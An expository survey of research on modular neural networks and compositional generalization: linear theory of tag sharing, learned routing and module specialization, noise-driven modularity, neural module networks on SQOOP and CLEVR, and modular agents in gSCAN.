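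The tag's contribution is never zero, but it can be very small. With ten features, one tag and r = 1, less than 0.1% of each compositional output comes from the tag when the network trains on all 1,024 examples. The tag matters more when there are few examples. Suppose the network trains on three of the four figures, with the blue triangle held out. Starting from weights near zero, gradient descent arrives at the smallest mapping that fits the three, and its colour output for the blue triangle is 2/(2 + r²) instead of 1. That is 0.67 for r = 1 and 0.33 for r = 2. A network that received only colour and shape would output exactly 1. The output is still positive in both cases, so a classifier that labelled any positive value "blue" would make no mistake. The theory measures how much a network relies on the tag, and some reliance is possible without wrong answers.

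### Splitting the output, the input, or both

A linear module that receives only some of the inputs, or produces only some of the outputs, behaves like a single network on a smaller dataset. Jarvis and colleagues can therefore reuse their formulas by setting some parameters to zero.

In the first design, one module produces the colour and the other produces the tag, while both receive the whole input. The two modules learn at their own speeds, but the colour module still uses the tags. Putting the final values into the formulas gives the colour output the same shares as before, 80% from colour and 20% from the tag. In a linear network that trains to the end, splitting the output changes the course of learning but not the final mapping. If the designer leaves even one tag block with the colour module, the two outputs again share a mode and the module learns much as a single network would.

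The same kind of equations apply when only the input is split, a case their analysis doesn't cover. If one module receives colour and shape, another receives the tag, and their contributions are added at every output, both modules reduce the same error, and the faster one leaves little for the other to learn. For the colour mode, the tag module's signal is r√(k_x/N) times as strong as the feature module's, or half as strong in the small dataset. If both start at 0.001, the tag module ends up supplying about 1.5% of the colour output. When k_x r² is larger than N, the tag module is faster and has the advantage.

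With both splits, one module connects compositional inputs to compositional outputs and the other connects tags to tags. The colour module has no access to the tag, so it learns to copy the colour. For the small dataset, the shares of the colour output are:

| Network | From the colour input | From the tag |
|---|---|---|
| single | 80% | 20% |
| output split | 80% | 20% |
| input split, small initial weights | about 98.5% | about 1.5% |
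| both split | 100% | 0% |

The exact condition is that the mapping between compositional inputs and outputs shares no mode with the rest of the mapping. Tags must have no effect on compositional outputs, and compositional inputs must have no effect on tag outputs. The fully split network is the only one Jarvis and colleagues analyse that meets this condition. For the colour answer alone, it is enough that the module producing it receives no tags.

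### Simulations and rows of digits

The simulated learning curves closely matched the formulas. In another set of simulations, Jarvis and colleagues trained linear networks on three of eight examples and tested them on the other five. The networks generalized when the data contained only compositional features, but the test error never fell when it contained only tags. When the data contained both, the networks generalized poorly even on the compositional outputs. Removing the tags from the output but not the input, which produces the dataset that the compositional module receives in an output split, did not solve the problem.

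The nonlinear experiment used images of three handwritten digits side by side, forming a number from 0 to 999. A convolutional network had to produce two labels for each image. The first identified each digit separately, using 3 × 10 output units, and the second identified the whole number, using one output unit for each of the 1,000 numbers. Jarvis and colleagues compared a single network with a split one, in which each label had its own convolutional layers with half as many filters. Both halves received the whole image, so this was an output split.

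In the single network, the error on the separate digits could not reach its minimum until the error on whole numbers had also fallen, and the network generalized much worse on the digit labels than the split network did. The split network learned the digits with almost no error in training or test, but its training error on whole numbers stayed at about 40% of the initial value. Neither network generalized on the whole-number labels. The experiment may not have tested only held-out combinations, since Jarvis and colleagues say only that a test number was unlikely to have occurred in training.

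The result supports their claim that sharing does harm, but it goes beyond their linear theory. In a fully trained linear network, an output split would not have changed the digit mapping. Here the split nearly eliminated the test error, and it also helped in the experiments of Li and of Madan and colleagues. The benefit must therefore come from something that the final linear mapping doesn't capture.

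### How far the theory carries over

One candidate is the code in the hidden layer, which can change even when the overall mapping doesn't. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study a linear network with two-valued colour and shape and all four combinations in training. They ask whether a change of shape moves the hidden code in the same direction for both colours. Their measure α, the cosine of the angle between the two directions, is 1 when the directions agree. At the end of training,

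α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)),

where ν_x is the strength, in the inputs, of the pattern that depends on colour and shape jointly, divided by the strength of the pattern for shape alone. The ratio ν_y is the same for the outputs.

Tags add to the joint pattern. If the small dataset also had shape among its outputs, both ratios would be 0.2 and α would be 0.67. Moving the tag outputs to another module makes ν_y zero and α equal to 1, even though the inputs still contain tags. Splitting the outputs can therefore give a module a cleaner hidden code, which later nonlinear layers could use. It is uncertain how much this explains the digit networks' results, because those networks used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Yang and colleagues found that networks with a smooth, saturating nonlinearity roughly follow the linear theory, but that in ReLU networks the code depends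 less on the outputs and more on the inputs.

Two years later, the original team extended the theory to ReLU networks in *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025). Following *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022), the paper describes a ReLU network as a set of linear pathways that switch on and off depending on the input. The network in the study receives an item and one of three contexts, and must output some properties that hold in every context and others that hold in only one. It learned one pathway for the common properties and three others, each active in two contexts. No neuron served a single context, although the context-specific properties could have been separated by giving each context its own pathway. The team proved that the arrangement the network learned is the fastest to learn of those available to it. With four or five contexts, each pathway other than the common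 one was active in all contexts but one. Ordinary training thus produced reusable structure, but not the strict separation that the linear theory requires.

Separation by design does help in nonlinear networks, at least on small problems. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks to compute a bell-shaped function of two numbers. The training inputs had the same sign and the test inputs had opposite signs, so the test combined familiar values in new ways. One network processed each number in its own module before combining the results. It did almost as well on the test region as on the training region, and its modules had learned the correct one-variable functions. A fully connected network did much worse on the test region. A network that had the same bottleneck but mixed the two numbers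 in its first layer also did much worse, so the bottleneck was not enough without separated inputs. Even the modular design failed in two or three of 20 runs, because another pair of functions fits the training region equally well.

### Who supplies the division

In all the successful cases so far, someone who knew the structure of the task chose how to divide the input, the output or both. Jarvis and colleagues leave open how a network could find the division itself, and they give an example of how the division can go wrong. Suppose a module should learn to recognize red, but many red objects in its training images have a Ferrari logo. The module may then learn the logo along with the colour. A designer can't disconnect the logo from an image as easily as the tag in the dataset family, which occupies its own input positions.

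In the theoretical model in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a network without modules needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For a network whose modules match those of the task, the number of examples doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions. But Boopathy and colleagues point to evidence that a modular architecture alone isn't enough, and they add a learning rule to align the modules with the task.

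Learning how to divide the input can take as many examples as the modules save. Qian and colleagues also started from fully connected networks and added noise that grew with each neuron's activity. This penalized connections that mixed unrelated inputs, and nonlinear networks developed separate modules without having them built in. Linear networks generally did not, so the linear theory doesn't explain how modules form this way. But the number of examples needed rose exponentially with the number of separate functions in the task. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, a network needs examples similar enough to show that changing the input has no effect, and such examples become rarer as the number of inputs grows. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) likewise reports that gradient descent reaches compositional structure only at certain depths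 and in certain sparse networks, and that which connections remain matters more than how many.

A correct division also doesn't make up for missing training facts. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, gives each object a learned position and each relation a learned displacement, so that following two relations means adding two displacements. The network must learn that some relation z equals x followed by y. Rydel proves that the training facts determine this rule only if every change to the positions and displacements that preserves the facts also preserves the rule. Extra layers don't change this condition. In one experiment the facts didn't determine the rule, and after further training, networks with two factor matrices got 3.2% of the withheld combinations right. When Rydel added one fact that was enough to determine the rule, they got 100% right. The condition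 resembles the rank requirement of Jarvis and colleagues, and Li later proved a more general one for discrete tasks.

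## Networks that must find their own division of labour

In the linear theory of Jarvis and colleagues, the designer supplies the division of labour. Without that help, a network must learn both what each module computes and which modules to use for each input, a choice called routing. In experiments where the right division is known, learned routing usually falls well short of it, even when the modules have learned something useful.

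### Tasks with a known division

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, made artificial tasks out of 2 to 32 rules. Each example contains some numbers x and a label c that identifies the rule to apply. In the simplest tasks, x has two parts and the answer is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂,

with different values of α and β for each rule. Other tasks use sequences, and the rule can change from one position to the next. The ideal division is one module per rule, so every modular network had as many modules as there were rules.

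They compared four types of network, all of which received both x and c:

- **Monolithic:** a single network computes the answer.
- **Modular:** each module m computes an answer ŷ_m and a score. The scores become probabilities p_m, and the output is the weighted sum Σ p_m ŷ_m.
- **Modular-op:** the same, except that the probabilities depend only on c.
- **GT-Modular** (for "ground truth"): an oracle sends each rule to its own module.

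Given enough capacity, each type of network can represent everything that the types below it can. The modular network could therefore behave exactly like the oracle network if training led it to that solution. Every training step used new examples, so a shortage of data can't be the obstacle either.

Across about 20,000 trained models, the oracle network did best in 61.4% of the comparisons, Modular-op in 20.5%, the monolithic network in 10.8% and the modular network in 7.3%. In a direct comparison, the modular network beat the monolithic one 59.6% of the time, usually by a small margin. With only a few rules, the monolithic network often did as well or better. The oracle's advantage grew with the number of rules and persisted on numbers with a wider spread and on sequences of a different length. Mittal and colleagues did not test held-out combinations.

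### Measuring collapse and specialization

A modular network can go wrong by leaving some modules unused, which is called collapse, or by using every module for everything. Mittal and colleagues measure these faults separately. Let R be the number of rules, all equally common, and p(m) the average use of module m. Their two collapse measures are

C_avg = R/(R − 1) · Σ_m max(0, 1/R − p(m)) and C_worst = 1 − R · min_m p(m).

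One of their three specialization measures is 1 − I(m; r)/log R, where I(m; r) is the information that the choice of module gives about the rule. The other two measure how close the network is to a one-to-one assignment, and how well the use of modules follows a change in the frequency of the rules. Lower is better for all five. With four rules and four modules, three simple cases give:

| Use of modules | C_avg | C_worst | 1 − I/log R |
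|---|---|---|---|
| one module per rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one module unused, another serving two rules | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 |
| every module used equally for every rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is a network with no collapse and no specialization, so even use of the modules is not enough.

Both collapse and poor specialization got worse as the number of rules rose. Modular-op did somewhat better than the modular network on both, which suggests that including x in the router's input causes part of the problem. But Modular-op was still far from the oracle. Gradient descent failed to find a one-to-one assignment even when the router received only the rule label.

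A possible reason is that, with a weighted sum, the error signal reaching module m is proportional to p_m, so a module with a small early advantage learns faster and the router gives it even more weight. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) describes the same feedback in networks that pick a single module per input. In those networks, a module that is never picked gets no training from the task.

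### Three earlier bottlenecks

Mittal and colleagues concluded that modular networks need further constraints. Researchers had already proposed several that limit what information modules can take in or pass to each other. Three of these proposals, from 2019 to 2021, are now mainly of historical interest.

Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, which Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, limit how many modules can read the input at each moment. The network processes a sequence, and each step has four stages:

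1. Each module forms a query from its own state and compares it with the current input and with an empty input of zeros.
2. The modules that pay least attention to the empty input win the competition. Their number is fixed in advance.
3. The winners update their states, each with its own parameters, and the other modules keep theirs unchanged.
4. The winners read from the states of all the modules through a further attention step.

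In one experiment, networks with six modules learned to classify handwritten digits by reading images of 14 by 14 pixels one pixel at a time. On images of 19 by 19 pixels, their accuracy was 73.4% with four active modules, 43.1% with five and 56.2% with all six, so accuracy did not rise steadily as fewer modules were active. The division of labour also did not always last. In a task with bouncing balls, the modules' activity at first followed the positions of the balls, but this match weakened as the predictions improved.

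The shared global workspace limits communication between modules instead. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021), modules compete to write into a small number of memory slots, which every module then reads. The team added this workspace to an earlier model whose modules communicated in pairs, and scored how well the model assigned different balls to different modules, with 1 being perfect. The original model scored 0.28. With the workspace, it scored 0.15 for two slots, 0.49 for four, 0.92 for five, 0.89 for eight and 0.35 for ten. The right number of slots helped a great deal, but someone had to find that number, and two slots were worse than no workspace.

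*Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu and colleagues, 2021) makes modules communicate through a shared codebook instead of sending arbitrary lists of numbers, much as people with different ideas of a cat can all use the word "cat". The system divides each message into G parts and replaces each part with one of the codebook's L entries, so a message carries at most G · log₂ L bits. Adding discrete messages substantially improved systematic generalization in transformers, modular networks and graph networks.

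Later papers developed Recurrent Independent Mechanisms further. *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) arranged the modules in layers, and *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2021) kept the competition for input while training different parts at different speeds. Large models now use sparse activation mostly in mixture-of-experts layers, an idea from 1991. A router sends each input to a few of many subnetworks, which adds capacity without a matching rise in computation. Designers usually add a term that balances the load between experts. This guards against collapse, but *Neural network task specialization via domain constraining* (2025) notes that it can hinder specialization, as the last row of the table would suggest.

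### Competition with balanced use

Rossigneux and Haroun try to get both balance and specialization from the training objective alone. They divide a layer of an image classifier into modules and, for each image, keep only the most active module switched on. If q(x) is the distribution of module choices for image x, and q̄ is its average over a batch of images, they add

average of H(q(x)) − H(q̄)

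to the ordinary training loss, where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A low first term means that each image has a clear favourite module. Subtracting H(q̄) rewards the network for using all its modules across the batch. Neither term uses the class labels.

With four modules and 100 classes of photographs, the choice of module carried 0.65 nats of information about the class, out of a maximum of 1.39 (ln 4). The figure for an ordinary network was 0.04. Accuracy with four modules was 57.8%, about one percentage point below the ordinary network's. With 16 modules, accuracy was 56.8%, compared with 51.0% for a learned router with conventional load balancing. Some modules came to respond mainly to particular subjects, such as dogs or vehicles.

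Rossigneux and Haroun found more mixed evidence when they switched off one module at a time. They assigned each class to the module it used most, then compared how much accuracy fell on the switched-off module's own classes with how much it fell on the others. In one layer the difference was 11.0 percentage points, hardly more than the 10.6 points in an ordinary network divided in the same way. In the next layer it was 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network.

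The modules specialize by dividing the images among themselves, but Li's proposal requires networks that divide the factors of each image. A module that received a whole blue triangle would have to identify both the colour and the shape, and it could fail on the new combination just as a shared network does. Rossigneux and Haroun did not test held-out combinations.

### Held-out pairs of operations

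Modules must work together on the same input to recombine what they have learned. *Attention for Compositional Modularity* (Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) tested this with short calculations. The network receives two numbers, two operations and a constant. Given 0.1, 0.04, "plus" and "times", it should add the numbers and multiply the result by the first number, which gives 0.014. It has 30 modules, applies two of them in turn, and gets feedback only on the final answer. Of the 25 possible ordered pairs of five operations, 20 appeared in training and five were held out.

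The most informative comparison is with a router that Ostapenko and colleagues call a structural oracle. They fixed which operation it read at each step (the first operation for the first step, the second for the second), but it had to learn which module to choose. It was the only router that reliably produced a low error on held-out pairs. Networks that also had to learn which operation to read did better than a monolithic network but much worse than the oracle.

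Two further tests suggest that the router is the weak part. In one, the team supplied modules that already computed every operation perfectly, leaving only the routing to be learned. Even then, only the structural oracle specialized perfectly. In the other, they took networks trained in the normal way, tried all 900 possible sequences of two modules on the held-out pairs, and kept the best result. The error was then very small for every modular design. The best of 900 attempts at a single number may be close partly by luck, but the two tests together make a fairly strong case that the router is the weak part.

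Bottlenecks helped when applied to the inputs of both the modules and the router. Each module could normally receive only two of the five input variables, and when Ostapenko and colleagues removed this limit, collapse increased with all three routers they tested. A learned attention step could choose the two variables about as well as a person could. One router based its choice of module on the numbers as well as the operations, and restricting it to one variable per step considerably improved specialization. In one run without this restriction, it used its modules fairly evenly, scoring 0.91 where 1 is perfectly even, but its specialization score was only about 0.25 out of 1.

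More varied tasks helped up to a point. Increasing the number of operations from three to five, and so the training pairs from 6 to 20, reduced every method's error on held-out pairs. Beyond five there was no consistent gain, and specialization often fell as operations increased from 10 to 15, except with the structural oracle. With only three operations, adding more examples of the same pairs made performance worse. More combinations also helped in Madan and colleagues' experiments with cars and viewpoints. This evidence for diversity concerns specialization and errors on new pairs. It is weaker evidence about collapse, which was never severe while the modules' input limit was in place.

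### Scarce connections

Training puts little pressure on a module to specialize if the module has the means to do the whole task. Béna and Goodman (2025) studied this in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, using two recurrent modules of 25 neurons each. Each module receives its own handwritten digit. The network must identify one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether they are both odd, both even or one of each. Each module therefore needs to send the other only one bit, indicating whether its digit is odd or even.

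Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. A standard measure of structural modularity is then

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when there are no connections. A value of 0.4 counts as very modular, yet the modules specialized only weakly even above it. The formula shows why this is less surprising than it sounds. At Q = 0.4, p is one ninth, which leaves about 69 connections in each direction to carry a single bit. Specialization rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum.

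Specialization also depended on the data and on the rest of the design. Modules specialized less when the two digits tended to be equal, because one digit then gave information about the other. Separate inputs encouraged specialization. When both modules received both digits, it appeared mainly in modules too small to recognize both. In networks with many connections between the modules, specialization dropped within a single example, as soon as the modules began to communicate. Béna and Goodman did not test new combinations, and they point out that even specialized networks do not always recombine what their modules have learned.

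### Noise that separates connections

Noise can penalize mixing in a similar way. Work on SCAN uses noise to limit the information in word representations. Qian and colleagues instead added noise to fully connected networks, and it changed their connections. Their main task had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different function of one input. The noise in each neuron had a variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the neuron's activity. The connections separated into four channels when α was 1 or 2, but not when the noise had constant strength (α = 0).

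For a network with one hidden layer, the expected extra error from the noise is

σ² · Σ W² |h|^α,

where σ sets the strength of the noise and the sum runs over all outgoing connections W. When α is 0, this is the ordinary penalty on large weights. A network can mix its signals in one layer and unmix them in the next without increasing that penalty, so nothing favours separate channels. When α is positive, the cost also depends on activity. Qian and colleagues used this formula as a penalty in deeper networks, without any noise, and again got separate channels. They have no complete derivation for nonlinear networks, but in their simulations the effect was strong with ReLU-type neurons and much weaker with neurons whose output levels off.

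In one of their experiments, two of the four inputs were entangled, so the network had to combine them before applying the separate functions. With the penalty, it did all the mixing in its first layer and kept four separate channels from there on. It had found the form of the input in which the task divides cleanly. The entanglement was only a rotation of two numbers, though, and the pixels of an image mix their factors in a far more complicated way.

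Finding the channels still takes exponentially many examples. Qian and colleagues estimate that if learning a function of one variable takes m examples, finding the division among D variables takes on the order of D · m^D. A learner that already knows the division needs only about m. For m = 10 and D = 4, that is roughly 40,000 examples compared with 10.

Their results on new combinations come from networks with built-in channels. Training on half of the possible inputs was usually enough for these networks in the bell-curve task, but the others came close only when trained on nearly all inputs. Networks with built-in channels also did much better on randomly generated wave functions with randomly chosen patches held out from training. These patches can lie far from the training examples, but they combine familiar values of each input. The networks that developed channels through the penalty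 were tested instead for resistance to noise, so it remains open whether learned channels generalize as well as built-in ones.

### When specialization appears

Modules specialized without supervision when the parts of the task were nearly independent and something made it hard for one module to handle them all, such as its small size, a narrow connection or noise that grew with activity. Specialization was unreliable when the router had to pick out the relevant information by itself, and it became harder as the number of rules or operations grew. A penalty for uneven use keeps all the modules busy but doesn't specify how to divide the task. In Ostapenko's calculations, little information was missing, only which variable to look at and when. The words of a question or an instruction can sometimes supply it.

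## Modules for the steps of a visual question or instruction

The wording of a question often gives the steps needed to answer it. To answer "Is there a red shape above a circle?", a system can find the red shapes, find the circles, look above the circles and check whether anything red is there. A neural module network has a small network for each kind of step and connects these modules differently for each question. Something must first translate the question into a module layout, a plan for which modules to use and how to connect them.

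### From a question to a layout

Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced the approach in *Neural Module Networks* (2015). Most of their modules exchange attention maps, which give each region of the image a weight. For the question about the red shape, the layout is

measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle]))).

The network works through it from the inside out:

1. One "attend" module marks the red shapes and another marks the circles.
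2. The "re-attend" module shifts the second map from the circles to the area above them.
3. The "combine" module keeps only the regions that both maps mark.
4. The "measure" module checks whether anything is left, and answers "yes" or "no".

A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, turns the question into a tree, and fixed rules turn the tree into a layout of modules. The ends of the branches become "attend" modules. Inner nodes become "re-attend" or "combine" modules, depending on how many inputs they have. The root becomes "measure" for a yes-or-no question and "classify" for any other.

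An attention map for a red shape acts as a bottleneck because it carries the shape's position but little else about it. Some steps have no such bottleneck. To answer "What color is the bird?", the network in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016) first finds the bird's pixels. A second module then averages the image features there and predicts the colour, but those features can still mix the bird's colour with its shape.

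In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017), the parser often failed on questions from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders. When it failed, the resulting network did not reflect the structure of the question. For "What material is the big purple cylinder?", the parser produced no fragment that mentioned the cylinder. That paper and *Learning to Reason* (2017) replaced the parser with a network that learns to predict layouts. In *Learning to Reason*, each module also learns which words of the question to use.

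### New pairs of letters and digits

In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) tested whether such networks can handle new pairs of familiar objects. Their dataset, SQOOP, has small images, each with five letters or digits in random places. Each yes-or-no question has the form "X relation Y", such as "A left of B". With 36 characters and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. Both characters always appear in the image, along with others that would make a similar question true, so a network has to check the positions.

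The difficulty depends on k, the number of different right-hand characters paired with each left-hand character in training. When k is 1, training covers 144 questions, or 2.9% of the total, and the test covers the other 4,896. When k is 18, training covers about half. Every training set has a million examples, so a smaller k means fewer combinations but more images of each.

The modular networks have three modules, one for each word of the question. In the tree layout, the modules for X and Y each process the image, and the relation module combines their outputs. In the chain layout, the image goes through the X module, then the Y module, then the relation module.

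The tree was almost perfect at every k. At k = 1, MAC, a general-purpose network that attends to different words over a series of steps, averaged 86.3%. FiLM, in which the question rescales the features of an image network, averaged 65.3%, and the chain barely beat the 50% expected from guessing. The chain performed badly even at k = 18, although it had little trouble when training included every pair.

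Having a module for each word was therefore not enough. The chain probably failed because its Y module receives the image only through the X module. If "A" appears with only "B" in training, the module for "A" can discard every other character. When Bahdanau and colleagues gave all three modules in the chain direct access to the image, accuracy rose to about the level of the general-purpose networks.

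MAC's average doesn't show how widely its accuracy varied between runs. Three of its 15 runs at k = 1 reached about 99.5% accuracy, and in the successful runs one step focused on X and another on Y. A general-purpose network can therefore learn to divide the question correctly, but training doesn't reliably produce that result.

### Learning the layout and the words

Bahdanau and colleagues then had the network learn whether to use the tree or the chain. It started with some probability of using the tree and adjusted that probability during training. They tried Find modules, which use the same weights for every word and rescale their features according to the word, and Residual modules, which have separate weights for each word.

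| Module | Tree probability at start | Accuracy, k = 1 | Tree probability at end, k = 1 | Accuracy, k = 18 | Tree probability at end, k = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 68.1% | 0.08 | 96.0% | 0.59 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 98.4% | 0.56 | 99.8% | 0.99 |
| Residual | 0.9 | 99.8% | 0.96 | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| Find | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.00 | 94.9% | 0.02 |
| Find | 0.5 | 99.2% | 0.94 | 99.8% | 1.00 |
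| Find | 0.9 | 99.6% | 1.00 | 99.9% | 1.00 |

At k = 1, networks that started at 0.1 did not converge to the tree layout. Even 0.1 is a high starting value, because the number of possible layouts grows exponentially with question length. The Residual network that started at 0.5 did not converge to either layout, but it still did well because its tree answers were about 99% correct and its chain answers were close to random. The Find network at k = 18 ended up almost entirely a chain and still reached 94.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the other results because networks built as chains failed badly at the same k.

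In another experiment, the tree was fixed but each module had to learn how much weight to give each word. Accuracy averaged 72.8% at k = 1, with wide variation, and 97.2% at k = 2, where nine of ten runs were almost perfect. Only one of ten MAC runs did as well at k = 2. To measure how cleanly the modules divided the two characters, Bahdanau and colleagues used

κ = min over w in {X, Y} of max over m in {1, 2} of α(m, w) / (1 − α(m, R)),

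where α(m, w) is the weight that module m gives to word w, and R is the relation. A κ of 1 means that each character has a module to itself, and 0 means that both modules ignore one of the characters. At k = 1, networks generalized well only when κ was high. At k = 2, many did well with a κ of about 0.6, so a little more variety in training made a precise division less necessary.

### How finely to divide the work

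A designer also has to decide how much each module should do. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, compared three degrees of division: one module for everything, one for each group of related sub-tasks (such as all colours), and one for each sub-task (such as "green"). They varied the degree of division in the image encoder, which extracts features; the intermediate modules, which the layout connects; and the classifier, which gives the answer. All their networks received the correct layout.

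The VQA-MNIST datasets contain handwritten digits that vary in category, colour, size and lighting, with 10 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 450 combinations. The questions are about the attributes of one digit, or compare the attributes or positions of two. Every network was close to 100% accurate on familiar combinations. On held-out combinations, networks with one image encoder per group did best, in some cases by about 15 percentage points. Networks with a single module at every stage did worst, and those with a module for each sub-task fell in between. Dividing the encoder helped more than dividing the later stages, and dividing only the classifier did not help.

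A plausible reason for this result is that an encoder for "green" alone sees green digits in only a few combinations, so it can mistake whatever accompanies the colour for the colour itself. An encoder for all colours needs features that work for five colours at once, and fewer accidental cues meet that requirement. Finer division also gives each module fewer examples, but this doesn't explain the result. When D'Amario and colleagues used ten times as many training examples on two of the tasks, without adding combinations, accuracy on held-out combinations did not improve. The extra images wouldn't have removed the accidental cues because they showed the same combinations.

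On SQOOP, D'Amario and colleagues compared only the intermediate modules. With five characters per image, a tree with one shared module scored 99.8% and a tree with a separate module for each word scored 99.96%. They then put only the two characters from the question in each training image, so each character always appeared with the same companion. Accuracy fell to 84% and 88.5%, even though the layout was still correct. The other characters in the original images were largely random, but now the companion was a clue to the character. The layout divided the question among the modules, but each module still received the whole image, including the companion.

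CLEVR-CoGenT tests new combinations of colour and shape within a single object. In training, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. The test swaps these colours, while spheres can have any colour in both training and test. D'Amario and colleagues took Vector-NMN, the best earlier module network, and replaced its single image encoder with eight, for groups such as colours, shapes and counting.

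| Image encoder | Familiar combinations | New combinations | New: naming the colour | New: naming the shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one for everything | 98.0% | 73.2% | 60% | 40% |
| one per group | 94.4% | 77.3% | 67% | 52% |

If the three shapes are equally common, a network that recognizes spheres but confuses cubes with cylinders because of their colours will name about a third of the shapes correctly. The original Vector-NMN did only slightly better. MAC and FiLM, which received no layout, both scored 36% on shape. On colour, MAC scored 68% and FiLM 66%. A correct layout therefore gave little advantage when the new combination was of shape and colour in a single object. Grouped encoders improved accuracy on naming shapes, but accuracy on whether two objects have the same shape fell from 89% to 79%.

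Grouping also did worse when the questions had a new structure. On CLOSURE, which combines familiar parts of CLEVR questions in new ways, grouped encoders lowered accuracy on all seven question types, by 5 to 23 points. D'Amario and colleagues suggest that having more modules increases the number of different networks that can be assembled. If training covers only some layouts, the networks assembled for the test may differ more from those covered in training. The best degree of division therefore depends on whether the objects or the questions are new.

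### Varied questions

Rahimi, D'Amario and colleagues (2023) found in *D3* that varied training questions about CLEVR scenes can help both kinds of network. In one dataset, counting questions mentioned only colours and sizes during training, while questions about whether something exists mentioned only colours and shapes. The test swapped these pairings. In another dataset, each kind of comparison used only one attribute to pick out the objects during training and a different one in the test. The team replaced 30% of the training questions with simple ones about a single attribute, such as "Is there a shiny object?"

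| Network | New attribute pairings, before → after | New comparisons, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | 46.6% → 71.1% | 53.3% → 56.6% |
| Vector-NMN, learned layout | 42.8% → 60.2% | 58.4% → 73.3% |
| Vector-NMN, correct layout supplied | 45.4% → 66.7% | 66.3% → 83.3% |

The module networks improved in both cases, while MAC improved little on comparisons. Another experiment used questions with up to two spatial relations, such as "Is there a block behind the cube to the left of the tiny ball?" With 100,000 training questions, MAC usually did worse than the module networks, and its performance depended heavily on the mix of easy and hard questions. With 600,000, it outperformed Vector-NMN with a learned layout. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that modular networks can benefit from every kind of variety they tested, including variety in attributes and question length, while single networks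 need more data to do so.

Some mistakes came from associations within the questions. If "behind" occurred only in yes-or-no questions during training, a network might answer "yes" when the test question asked for a number. Such confusion affected about 48% of answers after training on the biased two-relation questions, but 9% when varied one-relation questions replaced 30% of them.

### Commands in a grid world

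Instructions also have steps. In gSCAN, an agent on a 6 × 6 grid receives a command such as "push a circle cautiously" and must produce the right sequence of actions. The grid is easier to divide than an image, because the input code for each cell has separate positions for an object's colour, shape and size. Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, divided the task among four modules:

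1. The perception module finds the agent, the direction it faces, and the target.
2. The navigation module plans a route from one to the other.
3. The interaction module decides whether to push or pull the target, and how many times.
4. The transformation module changes the whole sequence to fit the adverb.

For "cautiously", the last module, the transformation module, has to insert "turn left, turn right, turn right, turn left" before every movement. For "while spinning", it adds four left turns before the agent turns towards its next square and moves. Ruis and Lake wrote rules that generate such adverbs and used them to add 150 new ones to the original four. They trained each module separately on correct inputs and outputs, and gave the additional adverbs only to the transformation module.

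The table compares their results with those of a general-purpose transformer trained without the four modules or the extra adverbs, from *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021). A response counts as correct only if the whole action sequence matches the target.

| Test | Original network | Modules | Extra adverbs | Both | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cautiously" after five examples | 1.1% | 11.4% | 76.3% | 80.0% | – |
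| "pull" with "while spinning" | 19.0% | 25.9% | 25.3% | 76.8% | 22.2% |
| yellow squares named by colour and shape | 30.1% | 59.7% | 22.9% | 59.7% | 99.9% |
| red squares as targets | 29.8% | 32.1% | 10.3% | 32.1% | 99.3% |
| circles of a certain size called "small" | 37.3% | 49.3% | 31.4% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| heavy squares that need two pushes | 95.0% | 94.1% | 93.7% | 94.2% | 99.98% |
| targets to the south-west | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

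The best earlier results on the two adverb tests were 10.3% and 33.6%. For "cautiously", the extra adverbs account for nearly all of the gain. For "pull while spinning", the agent had pushed and walked while spinning in training, but had never pulled while spinning. The network needed both the modules and the extra adverbs for this test, though its results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 27 points.

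The gain on "cautiously" is weaker evidence of systematic generalization than it looks. Almost all of it came from adding a single adverb that made the agent look right and then left, instead of left and then right. Adding many adverbs of other kinds hardly helped. Ruis and Lake suggest that the network may be copying its nearest known example.

The transformer had the opposite strengths. It nearly solved the tests of colour, shape and size, on which the modular network was often wrong, but it failed on the adverbs. With only one training example of "cautiously", it produced no correct sequences. It still reached the right square 98% of the time in that test and 88% of the time in the spinning test, so it rarely had trouble finding the target, but it could not combine a familiar verb with a familiar adverb.

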